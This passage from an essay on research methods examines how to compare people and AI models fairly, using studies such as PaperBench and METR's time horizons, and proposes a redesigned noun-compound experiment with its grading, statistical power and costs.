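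Memorization is unlikely to explain GPT-4's performance, although Hodel and West had published their puzzles before its training data ended. Webb and colleagues made new puzzles from a different shuffled alphabet, and GPT-4 with code did almost as well on them.

Webb and colleagues take the result to show that GPT-4 can reason by analogy but has trouble counting. They compare the shuffled alphabet to the incidental demands that can make young children or animals fail a test of something they can do. They acknowledge that people don't need to write code to count the items in a list. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-4 could find the rule in an unfamiliar puzzle. It doesn't show that GPT-4 equals people without a tool, since people did better when neither side had one.

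GPT-3's results on the compounds that Li and colleagues made from random strings of letters are ambiguous in the same way, because the model may simply have mixed up which string stood for which thing.

### What longer reasoning adds

A model's nearest equivalent to extra thinking time is writing more reasoning before it answers. *Exstill* cites figures for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model with an adjustable effort setting. Raising the setting from 25 to 100 increased its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, and the model generated about 2.5 times as many tokens. On a mathematics competition, the typical answer grew from 4,600 tokens to 11,400.

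A gain of nine points is nearly as large as GPT-3's lead over the crowdworkers, so a model's reasoning setting could decide a close comparison. But the benefit varies, and *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that higher settings often added a lot of reasoning and only a little accuracy. In a typical run with reasoning turned on, reasoning made up about 95% of the cost. *Exstill* also cites evidence that models trained to reason about general problems got worse at financial ones.

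Those benchmarks mostly have one correct answer that a chain of steps can reach. For conceptual combination, the closest evidence is Song and colleagues' scores for o1, which reasons before answering, and GPT-4o, which answered a plain prompt. o1 averaged about 13 points higher on canceled properties (such as the crispness an apple loses when it rots) and 12 points higher on completing phrases, but only 3 points higher on emergent properties (those that neither part of the combination has). The two models also differ in training, so we can't attribute these gaps to reasoning alone. If reasoning does explain them, it helped least when the task was to come up with an emergent property.

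A cleaner experiment keeps the model the same and removes the reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025), researchers had models skip the written reasoning and make several attempts instead. On MiniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, one attempt with reasoning solved 34.8%. Several attempts without it solved 36.4%, with about a quarter of the tokens and less than a sixth of the delay. On competition mathematics, a mid-sized model did worse without reasoning when it had one attempt, but many attempts almost closed the gap.

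Extra attempts help with formal proofs because a program can check each one and keep any that works. No program can reliably check an explanation of "chocolate crocodile", so a model that made ten quick attempts would have to choose one and might choose badly.

### Whether models and people slow down on the same items

Researchers could match effort more easily if a model's reasoning grew longer on the same items that take people longer. In 2025, Andrea de Varda and colleagues found strong correlations between the length of a model's reasoning and the time people take, but several researchers published critiques. One point of dispute is whether the written reasoning accurately records how the model reaches its answer. In their replies, which Hu and Wang list, de Varda and colleagues maintain that the reasoning can account for the effort of human thinking even if it isn't an accurate record.

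Later studies extended the result to tasks that depend more on judgment. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* had people and models choose the more plausible explanation. The models' reasoning length still correlated with people's response times after the researchers controlled for question length, and counting only correct answers made no significant difference. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) reported a similar pattern for dilemmas about which online posts to remove. The paper warns that such correlations don't show that people and models reach their decisions in the same way.

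*Pseudowords as probes* (2026) compared people's response times with models' reasoning length on 50 items built from made-up words and found no general correspondence across models, though OpenAI's o4-mini did use more tokens on the items that took people longer. With 50 items, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a weak relationship. Still, the evidence for a correspondence is weakest for made-up words, which are closer to new noun compounds than arithmetic is.

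Hu and Wang found that changing a model's effort setting made no difference to how closely the length of its reasoning followed human response times. They tested only two models, both from OpenAI's open GPT-OSS family, so other models may behave differently. But for these two, the result gives no reason to treat any setting as equivalent to 30 seconds or five minutes of human thought.

### Reproducing research papers over one or two days

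Another approach is to give both sides the same number of hours and record their progress. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) did this in *PaperBench*, where they asked people and AI agents (models that can run programs and browse the web) to reproduce the findings of recent machine-learning papers by writing all the code from scratch.

The participants were eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one. They worked part-time for up to four weeks and logged their hours. OpenAI's o1 ran for 36 hours on each of the same four papers. The researchers saved copies of the work at intervals, and a language model graded it against a detailed list of requirements.

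o1 scored higher at first because it wrote a lot of code quickly, but it made little progress after the first hour. People started slowly, perhaps because they were still reading the paper, and overtook o1 after about 24 hours. On the three papers that people worked on for 48 hours, they scored 41.4% and o1 scored 26.6%. A three-hour contest would have gone to o1 and a two-day contest to people, with the same papers and the same grading.

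Several conditions favored people. Three people attempted each paper, and after a week the researchers continued only the best attempt, whereas o1's score was an average of three runs. Participants could also use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, so the human score partly reflects a model's help. The human lead of 15 points may therefore overstate how much better than o1 one typical person would have done without AI help.

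o1's slow progress was partly a matter of elicitation. In the main experiment, which covered 20 papers, agents could stop whenever they liked, and most of them stopped early, saying that they had finished or were stuck. The researchers then removed the option to stop and told the agents to work in small steps. The table shows the average scores with a 12-hour limit.

| Model | Free to stop | Had to continue, with new instructions |
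|---|---|---|
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |

The change nearly doubled o1's score and lowered Claude's, which reversed their ranking. Extending o1's time limit from 12 hours to 36 added only 1.6 points. A longer limit helps only if the test-taker uses the time well, and this also seems to be true of people on creativity tests.

o1 dates from December 2024, and newer models can work productively for much longer, so the 24-hour crossover is out of date. It remains a good example of how a comparison at a single time limit can mislead. There may be a crossover for noun compounds too, at 30 seconds or at five minutes, but a study that gives people only one amount of time can't find it.

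### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses human working time in a different way. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on software tasks and recorded how often each model succeeded on them. They then fitted a curve to each model's results:

$$p = \sigma\bigl(\beta(\log h - \log t)\bigr)$$

Here *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes people, and β controls how quickly *p* falls as *t* increases. The function σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero, so the model has a 50% chance of success when *t* equals *h*, its time horizon.

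A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The time people take is also only a rough measure of how hard a task is for a model. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

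The human times also depend on knowledge and effort. METR hired people who had about five years' experience on average but were new to each project, and asked them to finish as quickly as possible. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on real tasks from METR's own software, so an hour's work for a maintainer could count as a task of 5 to 18 hours. The models' success rates were in line with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict.

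METR calculates a task's length from successful human attempts only. On the longer tasks in the 2025 study, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, or 51%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for the failures raises models' time horizons by 28–47% but hardly changes the estimated rate of progress.

Some of those failures may reflect low effort. According to *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, METR has given little weight to people's success rates because participants had poor incentives to finish long tasks. The post argues for using those rates anyway, because requiring models to keep a fixed success rate as tasks get longer holds them to a standard that people don't meet either. Both positions are reasonable. If half the participants gave up for lack of motivation, the human success rate is too low to be a fair standard.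 But if they failed because the tasks were hard, a model that succeeds half the time already matches them.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended METR's tests to much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. But most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates.

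Cost is one reason for relying on estimates. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that if two people each attempted 50 tasks lasting 32 hours apiece, the work would take 3,200 specialist hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. The noun-compound study had 105 items that took perhaps half a minute each, so a much better human baseline would have cost far less.

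Models did less well on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The best models had improved on the design task over the previous year, from clearly below METR's standard to borderline. As with explaining a compound, no program can check the answers to these tasks. But there were few tasks, and they required specialist skills, so the results are weak evidence about who would do better at explaining new compounds today.

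### Equal minutes, equal cost and equal attempts

Researchers who match effort still have to choose what to make equal, such as time or money. Suppose a crowdworker explains a compound in 29 seconds for 12 cents, while a model takes 3 seconds and costs a tenth of a cent (the model's figures are invented). The model could make about 10 attempts in the same time, but 120 for the same money.

| What is equal | Answers from the person | Answers from the model |
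|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1 | 1 |
| Minutes, with one copy of the model running | 1 | 9 |
| Cost | 1 | 120 |

Giving both sides the same number of attempts stops the model from winning through repeated tries, but a single attempt can contain a few words of reasoning or many thousands. Giving both sides the same time limits a person much more than a model, because the tester can use faster hardware or run a hundred copies of the model at once. This matters most for work that is easy to divide, such as listing uses for a brick. METR excludes such work from its long tasks. It counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks rather than one thousand-hour task.

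Studies also differ in how they count a person's time. PaperBench included the hours in which a participant's computer ran experiments unattended. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) counted only active human time, and gave people working with AI eight hours of it to speed up a program. If a model works alone for an hour while its user is at lunch, that hour counts under PaperBench's rule but not under METR's. In the METR study, people with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 got in eight.

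Giving people and models the same budget can produce a different winner than giving them the same time. A 12-hour run of o1 on one PaperBench paper cost about $400. At $50 an hour, $400 would pay a specialist for eight hours, and at that point o1 was still ahead. People would have reached the 24-hour point for $400 only if they were paid less than about $17 an hour. A company might therefore have chosen o1 to save money, but it would have chosen people if it needed the best result within two days.

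The cost comparison also changes as prices fall, even if neither side gets better at the task. If the price of running a model halves, the same budget buys twice as many attempts or twice as much reasoning, which may raise the model's score.

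## What a fair human baseline would control

Researchers who want a fairer comparison first have to decide which differences between people and models to remove. Some argue that broad knowledge and speed are part of what a language model is, so the results of a test without them are irrelevant to users. Others reply that no one can say a model is creative or understands something without having tested people under comparable conditions.

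### The case for leaving the model's advantages in

Someone who asks a model what "chocolate crocodile" means benefits from everything the model learned in training. That is a reason to count this knowledge when testing the model, just as we count medical training when testing doctors. It's also unclear what ability a language model would have without this knowledge, because it learned to put words together from the same text it learned about chocolate bunnies from.

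Millière and Rathkopf argue for this view on philosophical grounds. They criticize "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model lacks real competence whenever it solves a problem differently from people. They argue that a model that has learned a general method of addition is competent at addition even if people use another method, whereas one that has memorized a table of sums isn't, because it can't work out a sum missing from the table. By this standard, a model can draw on thousands of familiar compounds and still be good at combining concepts, as long as it also handles compounds unlike the ones it knows.

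Researchers can also be too generous to people. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses what the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls anthropofabulation, the habit of judging other minds against an inflated view of human ability. For example, a researcher might expect near-perfect grammar from a model while excusing people's slips. Researchers running a new noun-compound study could make the same mistake if they gave people more time, better pay and a search engine but gave the model a bare prompt.

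### The case for comparable conditions

If the people in a comparison were hurrying, a model's higher score is weak evidence that it has greater creative ability. Millière and Rathkopf say that a meaningful comparison puts similar incidental demands on both sides, and they list instructions, examples and motivation among the conditions that can distort it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also warns against seeing human traits in a model too readily and against dismissing an ability because the model doesn't exercise it in a human way.

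It isn't always obvious which conditions are comparable, though. In *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025), Goldberg, Rakshit and colleagues re-examined a study in which people understood simple English statements better than models did. That study let people reread the statements. When Goldberg and colleagues restricted rereading, people's accuracy fell to 73%, below GPT-4's 81%. They concluded that the earlier study had overestimated people and underestimated models, and kept that conclusion in the journal version, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026).

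A model can use every word of its prompt while it answers, much like a person who still has the page open. A researcher who wanted to give both the same access to the text would therefore let people reread it. Someone testing how well people follow speech would restrict rereading, and would reach the opposite conclusion about whether people or the model did better.

Both sides of the dispute can accept that a claim about ability requires similar instructions and motivation. They mainly disagree about knowledge. Since researchers can't easily remove a model's knowledge, a good compromise is to vary what people can look up and measure how much their scores change.

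### Testing people and AI together

Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, propose asking a different question. They want researchers to make more use of "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve a task together, because they think tests of AI alone steer developers toward replacing people. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* summarizes the result of such a test as a function:

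$$Y = f(K, L)$$

*Y* is the team's performance, *K* is the model's budget of tokens or computation, and *L* is human time in minutes. Setting *K* to zero gives the score of people working without the model, and setting *L* to zero gives the model's score. Researchers can also calculate how much each extra minute or token adds to performance.

This would be useful for noun compounds even to readers uninterested in teams, because it replaces a single human score with a curve. Suppose people scored 73% with half a minute per compound and 85% with three minutes. Readers could see how long people need to match the model without deciding how many tokens equal a minute of thought. However, the function has no term for knowledge, and people working alone for three minutes might rely on memory or use a library, so each case needs its own curve.

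A team's score also can't show who combined the concepts. *CentaurEval* (2025) tested people alone, AI alone and both together on programming problems. In its logs, the best performers reasoned with the AI to find better solutions, so the joint result can't be attributed entirely to either the person or the AI.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues also favor testing people and AI as a team in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026), but they accept that testing AI alone measures something different and would keep it for inexpensive screening. They cite Bansal and colleagues, who found that the most accurate AI isn't always the best teammate, because people can find it harder to predict. A model that beats people at explaining compounds might therefore be less helpful to a dictionary editor than a weaker one.

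The table matches each question to a suitable design.

| Question | Conditions for people | Conditions for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Who does better as normally used? | The usual workers, pay and tools | The usual prompt, settings and tools |
| Who does better at their best? | Skilled writers with ample time, good pay and any source except AI | The best prompt, the highest reasoning setting and web search |
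| Who combines concepts better, given equal knowledge and effort? | Random assignment to different times and look-up rules | The same new compounds, with different amounts of help and reasoning |
| How much does the model help people? | Some work alone and others with the model, for the same time | Also tested alone |

### Redesigning the noun-compound study

A new study could test whether haste and limited knowledge lowered people's scores in the experiment by Coil and Shwartz. It would randomly assign people to four conditions:

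- 30 seconds per compound, from memory;
- 30 seconds per compound, with look-up;
- three minutes per compound, from memory;
- three minutes per compound, with look-up.

Thirty seconds, including typing, is close to the pace that the original pay implied. In the three-minute conditions, the next compound would appear only after the full three minutes, so nobody would gain by rushing. People allowed to look things up could use a dictionary, an encyclopedia and a search engine with AI answers turned off. Researchers would log their searches to see whether they had looked up the separate nouns or found a similar compound to copy.

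The model would also be tested with and without ten worked examples, and with reasoning either off or set high, making four conditions. People would practice on the same ten compounds and get feedback based on the graders' scale. This would give people and the model similar guidance and show people what earns a bonus, which may have been unclear to those in Sarrazin's experiment.

Pay should reward good answers without penalizing slow ones. People could earn an hourly wage, plus 50 cents for each good explanation or 10 cents for skipping a compound. Someone with more than a 20% chance of writing a good explanation would earn more on average by trying, and someone with no idea would have no reason to submit filler. The main analysis should count skips as failures, but the researchers should also report how often people skipped. The model should also be allowed to skip.

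Each person and each run of the model could consider several ideas but would have to choose only one answer per compound to submit for grading. Since crowdworkers sometimes use chatbots without being asked to, the researchers should supervise the sessions in person or by video.

The compounds should be newer than the model's training data and made from familiar nouns. A separate panel should judge which ones make sense, so that the researchers' ideas influence the test less.

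### Grading on a scale

Coil and Shwartz recommended a more detailed evaluation in future because their yes-or-no grading had penalized some reasonable answers. A four-point scale would give partial credit to sensible but vague answers. The example answers below are invented.

| Score | Standard | Example for "chocolate crocodile" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ignores one noun or makes no sense | A large reptile |
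| 1 | Mentions both nouns but hardly explains the connection | A crocodile related to chocolate |
| 2 | Gives a sensible meaning but leaves out something important | An animal made of chocolate |
| 3 | Gives a clear, specific and plausible meaning | Chocolate in the shape of a crocodile |

Graders should accept any plausible meaning, so "a crocodile as brown as chocolate" could also earn full marks. Dictionary editors or linguists would be suitable graders if they practiced with the scale first. They shouldn't know whether a person or a model wrote each answer, and the study could limit every answer to 15 words so that length doesn't give the model away. Asking graders afterwards to guess the source of each answer would show whether these precautions worked.

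Three graders could score each answer independently, and the researchers would average their scores rather than take a majority vote, which *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns can suppress legitimate disagreement. *STREAM (ChemBio)* also cites evidence that AI graders tend to favor answers from their own model family, which is a good reason to pay for human graders when comparing people with models.

Ratings on a scale still require a large sample. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, simulated rating studies using data from several large studies. In typical conditions, a study with three graders and 100 items could reliably detect only differences of at least a fifth of the scale, or 0.6 points on the scale above. Yet in their survey of papers from a major 2019 conference, 69% of rating experiments used 100 items or fewer.

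### How many compounds the study needs

Researchers often aim for 80% power, meaning that if a real difference of the expected size exists, the study has an 80% chance of finding it statistically significant. Suppose the true rates of acceptable answers are the ones Coil and Shwartz observed, 83.81% for the model (*p*₁) and 73.33% for people (*p*₂), with an average of *p̄*. If each side explains different compounds, the number needed per side is

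$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 240$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 from the target of 80% power. Rounding the rates to 84% and 73% first would give 218, because it makes the gap slightly larger.

With 105 compounds per side and one answer to each, a study would have about a 46% chance of detecting a true gap of this size. That figure is useful for planning a repeat, but Card and colleagues advise against using power calculated from an experiment's own result to judge that experiment. They also note that significant results from small studies tend to exaggerate the true difference. If the true gap were half as large, the study would need about 960 compounds per side.

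Giving both sides the same compounds usually reduces the number needed, because differences in difficulty then affect both sides. If one side succeeded and the other failed on a quarter of the compounds, about 177 would be enough. If this happened on a fifth, about 141 would be enough. But if the two sides' failures were unrelated, the study would still need about 240.

Other research supports using shared items. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) found that paired designs gave more precise results in nearly all the comparisons it examined. In *Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (2026), a test of language models, sharing items made the smallest detectable gap 41% smaller. Without shared items, a study would need nearly three times as many items for the same precision.

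These calculations treat every answer as independent, which is unrealistic when one person explains many compounds. If each person gives *m* answers and the correlation between them is ρ, the effective sample size is the number of answers divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 20 answers per person and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 2.9, so the 240 human answers, from 12 people, would carry about as much information as 83 independent ones.

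A better plan is to have 36 people in each human condition explain 20 compounds each, which would give three answers for each of the 240 compounds. The four conditions would need 144 people in total. Because people differ, the 720 answers in each condition would be worth only about 248 independent ones. Three answers to the same compound are also likely to be similar, so the researchers should simulate the whole design before recruiting anyone, as Card and colleagues recommend.

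Running a model more times on the same compounds does not replace testing it on more compounds. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) used a standard formula to plan an AI coding experiment, then ran each of 36 tasks 13 times. Results from the same task were so similar that the 468 runs carried only as much information as about 38 to 195 independent runs, depending on the model and the measure. The paper concluded that the planned statistical power no longer applied. *AMEL* (2026), a study of bias in models' judgments, estimates that its 8,387 scores carry about as much information as 870 independent ones.

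### Splitting a gap into time, look-up and a remainder

Suppose the redesigned study produced the following invented results. The table shows the percentage of people's explanations that earned at least 2 points.

| Time per compound | From memory | With look-up |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 72% | 74% |
| Three minutes | 79% | 86% |

The model scores 90% with examples and reasoning. It leads people by 18 points when they have 30 seconds and work from memory, but by only 4 points when they have three minutes and can look things up. The extra time and look-up together account for 14 of the 18 points.

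Dividing the 14 points between time and look-up is harder, because the effect of each depends on the other, which statisticians call an interaction. Extra time adds 7 points for people who work from memory, but 12 for people who can look things up. Look-up adds 2 points when people have 30 seconds and 7 when they have three minutes. This makes sense, because 30 seconds leaves little time for a search.

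| How the researchers divide the gap | Time | Look-up | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add time first, then look-up | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Add look-up first, then time | 12 | 2 | 4 |
| Average the two | 9.5 | 4.5 | 4 |

All three rows fit the same data. The average is only a convention, though it looks like a neutral compromise. The 5 extra points appear when people have both time and look-up, so they can't be attributed to either change alone. Researchers should publish all four human scores and avoid statements such as "haste explains half the gap".

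The remainder might come from a better ability to combine concepts, from graders' taste for the model's prose, or from patterns in the training text that people didn't find in a search. Its size also depends on how researchers run the model. If the model scored 80% with no examples and no reasoning, people with time and look-up would lead by 6 points. Researchers should therefore choose the main comparison before they see any results. Since people get practice and time to think, the best match is the model with examples and reasoning.

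Random variation makes it even harder to separate the effects of time and look-up precisely. Detecting a 5-point interaction with 80% power would take about 2,100 independent answers in each human condition, while detecting the 14-point difference between the lowest and highest human scores would take only about 130 per condition. A modest study could therefore show that the conditions greatly affect scores without showing how much of the improvement comes from each.

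### What the researchers should report

*STREAM (ChemBio)* was designed for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, but much of it also applies to tests with noun compounds. Each of its 28 criteria has a minimum requirement and a higher one for full credit. For a human baseline, the minimum includes reporting how much time people had and what resources they could use. Full credit also requires reporting how long they spent, how the researchers motivated them, and how uncertain their scores are.

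The standard also requires researchers to report who the graders were, whether they knew the source of each answer, how many scored each item and how often they agreed. For the model, researchers must report the exact version, prompts, sampling settings, limits on computation and number of runs. All of this must appear in the same document as the result, so readers don't have to search for it in an earlier paper.

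Coil and Shwartz published before the standard existed, and they describe the workers' pay and entry requirements. But their paper doesn't say how many people wrote explanations, how long they took or how often the graders agreed. Those three facts would have made it much easier to assess their suggestion that workers rushed.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) checked how well AI developers' reports met the standard. They chose three detailed reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. The missing items included full details of elicitation and a statement of what evidence would have changed the conclusions. The reviewers had helped write the standard,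 and they acknowledge that others might score the reports differently.

The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts, Gemini scored higher on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. But on the virology test, the experts had to find every correct option, while Gemini had to pick only one. This mismatch, which Reed and colleagues disclose, shows how hard it is to add a fair human baseline afterwards.

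The format of that test also affected comparisons between models. Both o3 and the earlier o1 scored 59% when they had to pick one option. When they had to find every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, a nine-point improvement that the first pair of scores alone would not have shown.

Complete reporting doesn't make a baseline fair. *STREAM (ChemBio)* assesses only what researchers disclose, so a study of hurried crowdworkers could satisfy it by fully describing their conditions. Researchers also need to say what their comparison is for. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* begins its advice by asking evaluators to state their intent and the context that the results should inform. For noun compounds, researchers could also say in advance what result would change their minds. For example, they might say they will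 stop attributing the model's lead to better conceptual combination if people who have time and can look things up score within three points of it.

### What the extra rigor would cost

At the original rate of pay, one human explanation of each of the 105 compounds would have cost $12.60, not counting the website's fees.

The four-condition study would cost far more. Its 144 participants would spend about 120 hours on instructions, practice and explanations, which would cost $2,400 at $20 an hour. Bonuses would add about $1,150 if 80% of their answers earned one. Three graders would each score 2,880 human answers and as many from the model. At 30 seconds per score and $50 an hour, grading would cost $7,200, about two-thirds of the nearly $11,000 total.

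A cheaper study could begin with two groups of people, one given 30 seconds and no look-up, the other given three minutes and look-up. If the model were tested only with examples and reasoning, the cost would fall to about $4,500. This study couldn't separate the effects of time and look-up, but it could show whether better conditions make a large difference. If they didn't, there would be little reason to pay for the other two groups.

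If the same people worked under both time limits, differences in skill between them would largely cancel out, making the comparison more precise. Kulveit and colleagues recommend such designs as one answer to the objection that human results vary too much. They would also reserve tests with real participants for cases where the results matter most, such as a model close to release.

Researchers don't need a new human sample for every model. They can keep the compounds private, store the human answers and mix them with each new model's answers for grading. Replacing the participants with AI simulations of people would be riskier. Kulveit and colleagues suggest such simulations only for early screening and warn that they probably underrepresent fatigue and the full diversity of real users. Simulated crowdworkers who never tire or rush would be of little use in a study of how much haste lowers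 human scores.
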